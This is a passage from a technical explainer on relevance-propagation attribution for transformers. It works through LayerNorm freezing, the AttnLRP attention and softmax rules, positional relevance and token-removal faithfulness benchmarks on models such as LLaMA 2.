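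Ali and colleagues measured the problem in two trained models by plotting the sum of the input scores against the output. One was a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, and the other was a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which classified handwritten digits cut into patches. With frozen attention weights and normalization scales, the sums stayed close to the outputs, and the researchers attribute the remaining gaps to biases in the linear layers. With gradient × input, the sums did not follow the outputs, and for the digits the two were "almost anticorrelated".

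Ali and colleagues call this surprising and do not trace its cause. The equation above gives one possible explanation for pre-norm models. When the branches together raise a logit, the embeddings receive a negative total, as in the one-token example.

### The LN-rule

The remedy of Ali and colleagues, the LN-rule, is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass:

$$\hat y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{[\,s\,]} .$$

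What remains is linear in $x$, so gradient × input conserves relevance. Written as a propagation rule, with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac1d)}{x_j - \mu}\;R(y_j).$$

The scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Ali and colleagues use $N$, the number of tokens, in place of $d$, the number of coordinates. Taken literally, their version subtracts an average over tokens and would pass relevance from one token to another. Language models center the coordinates of each token separately, so the LN-rule leaves each token's total unchanged. Arras and colleagues write the modified layer in PyTorch's form, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Any relevance assigned to $\beta$ stays with it, as with other biases.

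RMSNorm has no mean to subtract, so the LN-rule becomes the identity rule and each coordinate keeps its relevance. In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean can make the scores of individual coordinates hard to interpret. For $x = (3, 4)$, the second output is 1, and with the scale frozen it equals $x_2 - x_1$, so $x_1$ receives −3 and $x_2$ receives 4. For $x = (103, 104)$, the output is the same, but the scores are −103 and 104. The token's total is 1 in both cases.

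Some implementations freeze the mean as well. *Playing the network backward* (2026) computes both statistics from a detached copy of the input and states that this preserves conservation. Under gradient × input, relevance is conserved only if the frozen mean is counted as a bias. For $x = (3, 4)$, the second coordinate would receive 8 and the frozen mean −7.

### A derivation from a zero reference

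Freezing the scale began as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues set out to derive it from deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the division $x_i/s(x)$ around the zero vector. There, the slope of each output with respect to the other coordinates is zero, because that slope is proportional to $x_i$. The Jacobian is diagonal, and each output has an expansion with a single input:

$$\frac{x_i}{s(x)} = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt\epsilon} + b_i .$$

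(The paper prints the slope as $1/\epsilon$, but with $\epsilon$ under the root it is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. The slope cancels later, so the slip does no harm.)

The remainder $b_i$ is enormous. For the coordinate $x_1 = 7$ in the first example and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the linear term is about 2,214 and the output is 1.4, so $b_1$ is about −2,212. Achtibat and colleagues then argue that, since only one input is left, the remainder can count as part of it. The input's share of the output becomes

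$$\frac{x_i/\sqrt\epsilon + b_i}{x_i/\sqrt\epsilon + b_i} = 1,$$

which is the identity rule. Dropping $b_i$ from both numerator and denominator gives the same result.

Assigning $b_i$ to $x_i$ assumes what the derivation was meant to justify. The other coordinates still affect the output through $s(x)$, and at a zero reference their whole influence is contained in $b_i$. The assignment therefore gives them no relevance for setting the scale, just as freezing does. The zero reference alone does not require this choice, since RMSNorm's Shapley values from the same reference give the other coordinates a share.

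Other treatments of the remainder also conserve relevance. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an earlier LRP variant by Voita and colleagues expands around the actual input and spreads the remainder equally over all coordinates. In the example with $x = (7, 5, 1)$, this gives scores of 2.16, −1.00 and 0.84, which sum to 2. But the third coordinate's score is more than four times the effect of removing that coordinate. The rule is also unstable for coordinates near zero, as it is when it redistributes a bias.

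The case for the LN-rule therefore has to come from experiments. Ali and colleagues used removal tests to compare attributions with and without the rule, and adding it to gradient × input improved the results on every dataset. Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP cannot show whether the rule helps, because both methods freeze the scale.

### Components that shrink the others

The main objection to freezing the scale is that it ignores competition between the parts of a residual stream. A large component increases the divisor and so shrinks the others, but the LN-rule gives it no relevance for this effect.

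Suppose components A, B and C write 1, 1 and 5 into three separate coordinates, so the root mean square is 3. Let the logit be $f = 6y_1 + 3y_2 = 3$, which doesn't use C's coordinate at all:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.89 | 0.89 | −2.78 | 0.00 |
| Shapley values from zero | 5.44 | 2.33 | −4.76 | 3.00 |
| Drop in $f$ when removed | 1.98 | 0.96 | −8.02 | −5.08 |

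The frozen scale is accurate for A and B but gives C no relevance, although removing C would raise the logit from 3 to 11.02. Gradient × input gives C the right sign but only about a third of the right magnitude. The Shapley values conserve relevance and also reflect C's influence, so conservation doesn't require ignoring the competition between components. But calculating them exactly requires the output for every subset of components, and A's value is almost three times the effect of removing A, because Shapley values average over cases in which C is absent.

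Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this effect at the final normalization. If replacing a component's output changes the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, and changes its direct contribution at the old scale by $\Delta D$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta f = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) f + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

For C, $\Delta D$ is zero and $S/S'$ is 3.67, so the whole increase of 8.02 comes from the first term. In trained models the ratio is usually much closer to 1, but the first term multiplies the entire logit, so even a small change in scale can matter. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of attention heads with outputs from unrelated text and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Averaged over many layers, the change in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure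 as rough because the fractions were so noisy that they capped them between 0 and 100%.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found a larger discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. It compared each head's contribution with the final normalization scale frozen to the effect of subtracting the head's output and recomputing the scale. The average difference was 49% of the average effect.

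Some neurons act mostly through the scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. They set neurons to their average activation, once with the final scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects on the loss did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and in some cases fixing the scale removed most of the effect. The LN-rule would give such neurons little relevance through the final normalization, even though they affect the model's loss.

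One reply is that the final scale cannot favor one token over another. Without a $\beta$, it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so C in the example lowers the model's confidence without changing the order of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons have a large effect on the spread of the output probabilities and little effect on which token ranks first. So the LN-rule is suited to explaining why a model preferred one token to another, but not why it gave that token a probability of 60% rather than 90%.

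Some of the measured competition may also be an artifact of the removals themselves. Rushing and Nanda suspect that the compensation through LayerNorm is a side effect of interventions that change the residual stream's norm in ways that did not occur in training. They suggest freezing LayerNorm during such experiments, which would bring the removals closer to what the LN-rule measures.

Baroni and colleagues offer more direct evidence that models can do without a variable scale. They replaced each LayerNorm divisor in the GPT-2 models with a constant, one at a time, and fine-tuned after each replacement. On a filtered text collection, the loss ended up only 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best comparison model. In the resulting models a frozen scale is exact, so the 49% discrepancy falls to zero. But the fine-tuning changed the models, so this does not show that the originals made no use of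 the scale. The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from about 0.019 to 0.034, and three neurons that regulate confidence stopped having any effect. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 points to a misplaced decimal.)

These replies are weaker for the normalization layers inside the network. Halving the input to an attention layer without biases halves both queries and keys, which divides the attention scores by four and can change which tokens the head attends to. Nanda considers treating the scale as constant justified only if the model does not use normalization for meaningful computation, and leaves open whether it does.

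More recent work suggests that it does. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined coordinates of the residual stream that are very large for almost every token. The weights $\gamma$ for these coordinates can be tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the coordinates contribute little to the normalized output and mainly rescale the others. When the researchers capped activations at 100 in a model with two billion parameters, training diverged. Adding a small learned gate after RMSNorm made these coordinates smaller and slightly improved the model.

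That last result shows that the rules are inconsistent. The half rule would assign half of the relevance to an explicit gate because the gate is a factor in a product, but the LN-rule assigns no relevance to a large coordinate for the same rescaling.

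## Softmax and the products inside attention

Each token supplies an attention head with a value, a key and a query. The keys and queries determine how much of each value the head copies. The head therefore multiplies the values by weights that depend on the same tokens, so gradient × input assigns relevance through the values and again through the weights.

### Why attention breaks conservation

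An example with two tokens, A and B, shows the problem. Suppose the model makes its prediction at B, and each query, key and value is a single number. B's query is 1 and the keys of A and B are 1.6 and 0.5, so the attention scores are also 1.6 and 0.5. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 8 and −8, and the logit is the head's output, 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4.

Gradient × input assigns 6 and −2 to the values of A and B. These already add up to the logit, so anything assigned to the queries and keys is added on top. The slope of the logit with respect to a score is $a_j(v_j - f)$, which is 3 for A and −3 for B. Multiplying these slopes by the scores gives 4.80 and −1.50 for the keys. The query contributes to both scores, so it receives the sum of these two amounts, 3.30. The total is 10.60, while the logit is 4.

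Ali and colleagues derive the surplus for any head. They treat the attention weights at position $i$ as probabilities and write $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ for the covariance under them. Leaving out the linear maps $W_V$ and $W_O$, which conserve relevance when they have no biases, their Proposition 3.1 is

$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, v)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

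Here $x_j$ stands for the tokens used as keys and values, and $x'_i$ for the tokens used as queries. In self-attention they are the same tokens. The covariance in the example is 3.30, and 4 + 2 × 3.30 = 10.60. Ali and colleagues state the proposition for scores and values with a mean of zero, but the formula holds without that assumption because the two extra terms in their general equation both equal the covariance.

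The covariance is positive when a head attends most to tokens whose values raise the logit, negative when it attends most to tokens whose values lower it, and zero when all the values or all the scores are the same. So gradient × input overstates the relevance of some heads, understates that of others and gets a few right, which distorts comparisons between heads.

### Freezing the attention weights

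Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head is then a linear layer with weights $a_{ij}$, and the 0-rule applies to each coordinate:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_{k} a_{ik}\,v_{k}}\,R(o_i).$$

In the example, A receives a relevance of 6 and B receives −2. Relevance is conserved, but the queries and keys receive zero. Ali and colleagues cite the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs as a precedent because it also assigns no relevance to gates.

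Yet the logit depends heavily on the query in this example. If the query were zero, both tokens would get a weight of 0.5, their values would cancel, and the logit would fall from 4 to 0. Freezing the attention weights explains what the head copied from the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them.

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, freezing the attention weights also helped less than freezing the normalization scale. One of their tests starts from a text of placeholder tokens, restores the original tokens from most to least relevant, and averages the probability of the correct class. On the film reviews of SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, freezing only the normalization scale raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Across nine datasets, freezing only the attention weights improved the score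 on six, by at most 0.025, and lowered it on two. Freezing them in addition to the normalization scale improved the score on all nine, by 0.001 to 0.015.

### AttnLRP's three steps

Achtibat and colleagues propagate relevance through the weights as well. Their method has three steps.

The output coordinate $o_{ip}$ is a sum of products $a_{ij}v_{jp}$, one per token. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among these products with the ε-rule, and then splits each product's share equally between weight and value, as the half rule does in a gated MLP:

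$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip}).$$

In the example, A's weight and value receive 3 each, and B's receive −1 each.

The second step takes relevance from the weights to the scores. For one query position, the softmax rule is

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

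The subtraction is there because raising one score lowers all the other weights. A positive score therefore receives positive relevance only if its weight has more than its proportional share of the total relevance. For a negative score, the condition reverses. In the example, the weights have a total relevance of 2, so A's score receives 1.6 × (3 − 0.75 × 2) = 2.40 and B's receives 0.5 × (−1 − 0.25 × 2) = −0.75.

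These add up to 1.65, not 2. The remaining 0.35 stays with a constant term.

Finally, each score is also a sum of products of query and key coordinates, so AttnLRP repeats the first step. The keys receive relevance of 1.20 and −0.37, and the query receives 0.82.

| Component | Gradient × input | Frozen weights | AttnLRP | Drop in logit when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
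| Value of B | −2.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Key of A | 4.80 | 0 | 1.20 | 5.96 |
| Key of B | −1.50 | 0 | −0.37 | −1.31 |
| Query of B | 3.30 | 0 | 0.82 | 4.00 |
| Constant term | none | none | 0.35 | none |
| Total | 10.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 | |

AttnLRP gives every score the correct sign, but the scores are much smaller than the effects of removal, which add up to more than three times the logit. Freezing the attention weights gives exact scores for the values but captures no other effects.

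Summing each token's components gives relevance scores of 4.20 for A and −0.55 for B under AttnLRP, compared with 6 and −2 with frozen weights. Setting A's whole embedding to zero would lower the logit by 8.98. Setting B's to zero would leave the logit at 4, because the effects of removing B's negative value and B's query cancel out. AttnLRP's score is closer to the effect of zeroing the embedding for B, while the frozen-weight score is closer for A.

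The table also shows that, inside a head, AttnLRP differs from gradient × input only in its two equal splits, because its softmax rule is the same as gradient × input. Values receive half of their gradient × input score, and queries and keys each receive a quarter of theirs. These fractions depend on the order of multiplication, since three factors in a single product would each receive a third.

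For language models, the ablation on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral described earlier favors sending relevance through the attention weights. For vision transformers the difference is small, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax there if efficiency is a priority.

### The constant term in the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues generally avoid constant terms. They argue that a function that is zero when its inputs are zero, such as a product or RMSNorm, should pass on all its relevance. The softmax, however, outputs $1/N$ for each token when all $N$ scores are zero, and this output can't be attributed to any score. They compare it to a bias and let it absorb a share of the relevance, as biases do in linear layers.

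This is a good reason to have a constant term, but it does not determine the term's size. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its tangent at the actual scores, and the constant in each weight is then

$$b_j = a_j\Big(1 - s_j + \sum_k a_k s_k\Big).$$

The constant is $1/N$ when all scores are zero. At scores of 1.6 for A and 0.5 for B, it is 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B. If both constants were 0.50, the two values would cancel and the constant term would absorb no relevance instead of 0.35.

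The gap becomes much wider when a head attends almost entirely to one token. Multiplying the query in the example by ten gives scores of 16 and 5, a weight of nearly 1 for A, and a logit of 8. The softmax is flat here, so the constants are 1.00 and 0.00. A's value receives 4, the constant term absorbs the other 4, and the query and keys receive almost nothing, even though setting the query to zero would remove the entire logit. AttnLRP thus assigns the least relevance to queries and keys when they concentrate attention most strongly on one token.

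When a head contributes $f$ to the logit and the covariance term is $C$, the constant absorbs $(f - C)/2$. A head with no covariance therefore loses half its relevance. This includes heads whose values are all the same, where it makes no difference which token the head attends to and frozen weights would give the right answer. A route through the values of ten attention layers keeps only $1/2^{10}$ of the relevance it would have with frozen weights, and only part of the relevance split off along the way reaches the tokens. If $C$ is greater than $f$, the constant is negative and the tokens receive more relevance than the head contributed.

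Achtibat and colleagues point out that when the softmax inside attention is flat, relevance still gets through via the values. A softmax on its own has no such alternative path. For a softmax that turns logits into probabilities, they suggest raising the temperature, dividing the logits by a larger number so that the output is less extreme. In their experiments, they avoid the problem by explaining logits rather than probabilities.

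### Adding a constant to every score

A softmax depends only on the differences between its scores. Adding the same number $c$ to all of them changes neither the weights nor the logit, so ideally it should not change the explanation either. Under AttnLRP's rule, the relevance of each score changes by

$$c\,\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

These changes add up to zero, because the weights add up to one. The total therefore stays the same, but the individual shares do not:

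| Added constant | Scores of A and B | Relevance of A's score | Relevance of B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.75 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 3.6, 2.5 | 5.40 | −3.75 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 11.6, 10.5 | 17.39 | −15.74 | 1.65 |
| −1.6 | 0, −1.1 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

In the last row, B's score receives all the relevance, with the opposite sign. This happens in practice because software usually subtracts the largest score before computing the exponentials. An implementation must therefore apply the rule to the original scores.

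Whether the ambiguity affects the tokens' relevance depends on where the constant comes from. Some models add a bias vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount. If the bias keeps its own share of the relevance, the tokens' relevance stays the same. A shift from a component that all the embeddings share does affect it. If such a component adds 2 to both keys without affecting the values, A's total relevance rises from 4.20 to 5.70 and B's falls from −0.55 to −2.05, although the attention weights and the prediction don't change. LayerNorm's mean subtraction has the same weakness.

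Frozen weights pass this test trivially, since the scores receive no relevance to redistribute.

### Earlier rules and exploding scores

Researchers applied LRP to attention in translation models before they applied it to transformers. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, used it to measure how much each word in the context contributed to the model's hidden states. Two later variants addressed transformers: Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Achtibat and colleagues compare their choices with the newer ones:

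| Variant | Softmax | Product of weights and values |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | identity rule (inferred) | 0-rule for each factor, which doubles relevance |
| Voita and colleagues | tangent, constant spread equally over the scores | $z^+$-rule for each factor, which doubles relevance |
| Chefer and colleagues | identity rule | 0-rule, then rescaling |
| Ali and colleagues | frozen | 0-rule for the values only |
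| AttnLRP | tangent, constant keeps its share | ε-rule, then equal split |

The entry for Ding and colleagues' softmax is an inference because they do not discuss it, but they skip nonlinear activation functions in general.

Chefer and colleagues proved that the 0-rule doubles relevance in a matrix product. They correct this by rescaling the relevance of the two factors in proportion to their absolute totals, so that the factors' combined relevance equals the output's. In a matrix product the two totals are always equal, so each factor keeps half. The result is therefore the same as AttnLRP's equal split, although Achtibat and colleagues derive that split differently and object that the rescaling does not follow from deep Taylor decomposition.

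To get the final explanation, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention map by the map's gradient, keep the positive part, average over heads and multiply the resulting matrices across blocks. The final scores are never negative and are not shares of the logit.

Their experiments also show that an older form of LRP can fail badly on a transformer. They applied the $z^+$-rule all the way down to the pixels of ImageNet photographs, then masked pixels in order of relevance. A vision transformer's average accuracy was 41.9% when they masked the most relevant pixels first and 43.5% when they masked the least relevant first, so the ranking carried almost no information. Their own method gave 17.0% and 54.2%.

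The identity rule and the equally spread constant both make the softmax conserve relevance. If the weights have relevances of 3 and −1, the identity rule passes 3 and −1 to the scores, and spreading the constant passes 2.57 and −0.57. Both pairs add up to 2 and both look reasonable, but problems appear at the next step down.

An attention score can be zero or close to zero even when its attention weight is not. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two query-key products, 2 and −1.999. If the softmax rule assigns this score a relevance of 1, the next step divides by 0.001 and assigns the products relevances of 2,000 and −1,999, each of which is then split equally between query and key. AttnLRP avoids this because its softmax rule multiplies by the score, so a score near zero receives almost no relevance and the multiplication cancels the later division.

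Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on LLaMA 2-7B. Their prompt contains a passage about Mount Everest and asks how high climbers got in 1922. They then explain the model's prediction of the first digit after "8,". With AttnLRP or frozen weights, the token scores lie between −4 and 4. The scores range from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ if the softmax uses the identity rule or an equally spread constant while AttnLRP's rules apply everywhere else, and the heatmaps look like random noise. Because of such instabilities, Achtibat and colleagues left the methods of Voita and Chefer out of their benchmarks.

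The huge scores follow from the rules themselves, so more precise arithmetic would not remove them. In exact arithmetic they would still add up correctly, but Achtibat and colleagues computed in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits, too few to recover a total of a few units from terms of $10^{15}$.

Chefer and colleagues describe a similar explosion in residual connections, where two large activations of opposite sign add up to 1. In the softmax, the explosion comes from assigning relevance to an activation that may be zero. Conservation alone does not cause it, since frozen weights conserve relevance without any instability.

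The two stable methods also differ on the Everest prompt. AttnLRP assigns the most relevance to the correct number in the passage, while freezing the attention weights assigns a lot of relevance to the start-of-text marker and unrelated words. This is one example, but removal tests measure this kind of difference over thousands of texts.

### Relevance for positions

The attention formula doesn't encode word order, except through the rule that tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Models add this information with positional encodings. Some add a position vector to each token's embedding. Most current language models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens.

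Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP for transformers has ignored positional encodings and so broken conservation. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and its position, so that positions can receive relevance too.

For encodings added to the embedding, the ε-rule is enough. With $E_i$ for the token's embedding, $P_i$ for the position vector and $z_i = E_i + P_i$, the position receives

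$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

If a coordinate of 4 is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from the position, the position gets a quarter of the coordinate's relevance. In DeiT, a vision transformer, positions received 16.8% of the total relevance in the smallest model, 22.4% in the middle one and 9.2% in the largest. Reporting only the tokens' part would omit these shares. This omission doesn't affect the totals from Ali and colleagues, who measured conservation at the sum $z_i$, which already includes the position.

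RoPE has no position vector, only a rotation matrix for each position. AttnLRP treats it as a fixed weight and passes all the relevance through to the unrotated query and key. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half. With tildes for rotated vectors, the rotation at position $i$ receives, in every layer,

$$R(\mathrm{Rot}_i) = \tfrac12\,R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12\,R(\tilde k_i).$$

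In a one-layer model, this would not change a token's total score, because the rotation's half returns to the position it came from. In deeper models, that half stops at the position where the head computed the query or key, instead of continuing down to the tokens that supplied its content.

An equal split between the vector and its rotation is hard to justify. At position zero the angle is zero and the rotation leaves the vector unchanged, yet the rule still assigns the rotation half the relevance. The half rule compares each factor with zero, but a rotation matrix of zeros would delete the query, so the natural comparison is with no rotation. What Bakish and colleagues call positional relevance therefore largely measures how much a position's queries and keys matter, whether or not word order plays a role.

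Another weakness appears with ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each score according to the distance between the tokens. Bakish and colleagues give the distance term its share of the score's relevance, then divide that share between the two positions $i$ and $j$ in proportion to $i$ and $-j$. (The paper omits the minus sign from the second share, but without it the shares don't add up to one.) One unit of relevance becomes 1,000 and −999 for tokens at positions 1,000 and 999, but 2 and −1 for tokens at positions 2 and 1, although ALiBi treats both pairs identically. None of the models in their experiments uses ALiBi.

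They also use ALiBi to argue that existing rules are unfaithful. In their example, queries and keys are zero and every value equals the same constant, so only positions can affect the output, and standard LRP gives every token a score of zero. But the example leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to one. The output would then equal the constant whatever the positions were, and scores of zero would be correct.

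The results are more persuasive than this argument. Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance, or removed the least relevant first, and measured the squared difference from the model's original output. Lower is better:

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Positions only | Tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB, restoring | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB, removing | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
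| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB, restoring | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB, removing | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice, restoring | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next token, restoring | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP in five of the six rows, sometimes narrowly. The largest gain is 39%, on Tiny-LLaMA. The paper's text gives 51.4%, but that figure is for positions alone. On DeiT, masking the least relevant pixels first left accuracy for the predicted class 2.8 to 6.3 points higher than with AttnLRP. When the most relevant pixels were masked first, the combined method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

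Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, and sometimes much better. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that it carries important information. We would also expect this result if the rotations simply receive half of the relevance of the queries and keys.

The results also don't show that restoring conservation caused the improvement. The proof that the RoPE rule conserves relevance depends on the underlying method conserving it too, and AttnLRP's softmax rule does not. Each token's final score also adds up only the positive contributions from its embedding and from its position in every layer, so the scores no longer sum to the logit. The improvement depends on this last step. When Bakish and colleagues dropped the layer-by-layer sum of positive parts in an ablation on LLaMA 2-7B, the error rose from 6.52 to 7.12 when restoring tokens and from 6.33 to 7.16 when removing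 them, which is worse than AttnLRP's 6.55 in the removal test.

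## Removing tokens in order of relevance

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Researchers usually measure this by removing tokens from the prompt in order of relevance score and recording the output logit after each removal. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring tokens first should lower the logit quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring tokens first should keep it high.

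### Removal curves for a five-token prompt

Removing the most relevant tokens first (MoRF) gives one curve of the logit against the number of removals, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) gives another. With $x^{(k)}$ for the prompt after $k$ of its $N$ tokens are gone, the area under a curve is the average logit along it:

$$A = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big), \qquad\qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}} .$$

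A faithful ranking has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area. Achtibat and colleagues therefore report the difference between the two areas, $\Delta A$, which is zero on average for random rankings. They take this measure from Blücher and colleagues.

Take the prompt "Great cast but slow plot" and a sentiment model whose logit is a plain sum. "Great" adds 4, "cast" adds 1, "but" adds nothing, "plot" subtracts 1 and "slow" subtracts 2, so the logit is 2. With these contributions as relevance scores, the curves are:

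| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| LeRF | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 |

The area between the MoRF and LeRF curves is 4.67, the highest any ranking can reach on this prompt. A method that found the right magnitudes but ignored the signs would rank "slow" second, ahead of "cast", "plot" and "but". Its MoRF area would be −0.17 and its LeRF area 2.17, halving the difference to 2.33.

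One can also start from an empty prompt and add tokens. Adding the most relevant first gives logits of 0, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 2, which is the LeRF curve read from right to left. Ali and colleagues use this as their activation test, but they record the probability of the correct class instead of the logit.

The second test, pruning, removes tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first. The score is the average squared change in the logits, so lower is better. In the example, the order is "but", "plot", "cast", "slow", "great". The logit goes through 2, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 0, and the average squared change is 1.5. The LeRF order would give 5, because "slow" has the lowest signed score but a large effect. Pruning tests whether a method gives scores near zero to tokens that don't matter, while the LeRF curve tests whether it finds the tokens that count against the output.

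### Small classifiers

Ali and colleagues ran both tests on nine datasets. Seven were text: film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, tweets labeled for sentiment, hate speech and emotion, and two collections of dialogue. The other two were graphs, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits cut into patches. The text classifiers started from BERT's embeddings and reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. The researchers replaced missing tokens with "UNK", the tokenizer's symbol for an unknown word.

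| Method | SST-2 activation (higher is better) | SST-2 pruning (lower is better) | IMDB activation | IMDB pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.872 | 1.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Frozen attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| LN-rule | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
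| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Gradient-weighted attention rollout is the method of Chefer and colleagues without LRP, with the attention weights themselves in place of their relevance.

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets in both tests, but how much each rule helped depended on the test. On SST-2, freezing the attention weights in addition to the normalization scale barely changed the activation score but lowered the pruning error by 12%. On IMDB, freezing only the attention weights slightly worsened the activation score but improved the pruning error.

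The activation and pruning tests can rank weaker methods very differently. On the handwritten digits, attention rollout without gradients scored 0.358 in the activation test, a little better than a random order at 0.324, but its pruning error was 115.2, much worse than the random order's 69.8. A single removal test is therefore weak evidence for a rule, even on one model and one dataset.

These experiments do not test the rules for MLPs, because Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient there. The "CP-LRP" in later comparisons is a more complete method than the one in the table. Achtibat and colleagues' version freezes the gates of gated MLPs. Arras and colleagues' version, which they call simply LRP, includes the identity rule.

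### LLaMA 2

Achtibat and colleagues extended the removal test to LLaMA 2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. For Wikipedia, they gave the model the opening of an article, up to 512 tokens, and it predicted the next token. For IMDB, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen model, and this classifier labeled 93% of the validation reviews correctly. Each test used 4,000 samples. They removed a token by setting its embedding to zero.

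| Method | Wikipedia, $\Delta A$ | IMDB, $\Delta A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| AtMan | 3.31 | −0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and records the effect on the output. The standard errors are at most 0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.05 on IMDB, so the gaps between the top methods are not sampling noise.

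The scores are in units of the logit. On Wikipedia, removing the tokens with the lowest AttnLRP scores first gives a logit that is 10.93 higher, averaged over the whole removal process, than removing those with the highest scores first.

Gradient × input does hardly better than chance on LLaMA 2. It did respectably on the small classifiers, where it beat gradient-weighted rollout on six of the nine datasets in the activation test. One likely reason for the difference is depth, since the method's errors compound from layer to layer.

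The second surprise in the table is that gradient-weighted rollout beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia and is only slightly behind it on IMDB. Rollout's scores are never negative, do not add up to the logit and come only from attention maps and their gradients, with no relevance passing through the MLPs, whereas CP-LRP conserves relevance at every layer apart from biases and stabilizers. AttnLRP leads on both datasets, and in the ablation by layer type, about half of its lead over CP-LRP came from the gated MLPs.

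Integrated gradients may be better than its score suggests. Achtibat and colleagues computed it with 20 points along the path, which is probably too few for a model with RMSNorm if the path starts at a zero embedding.

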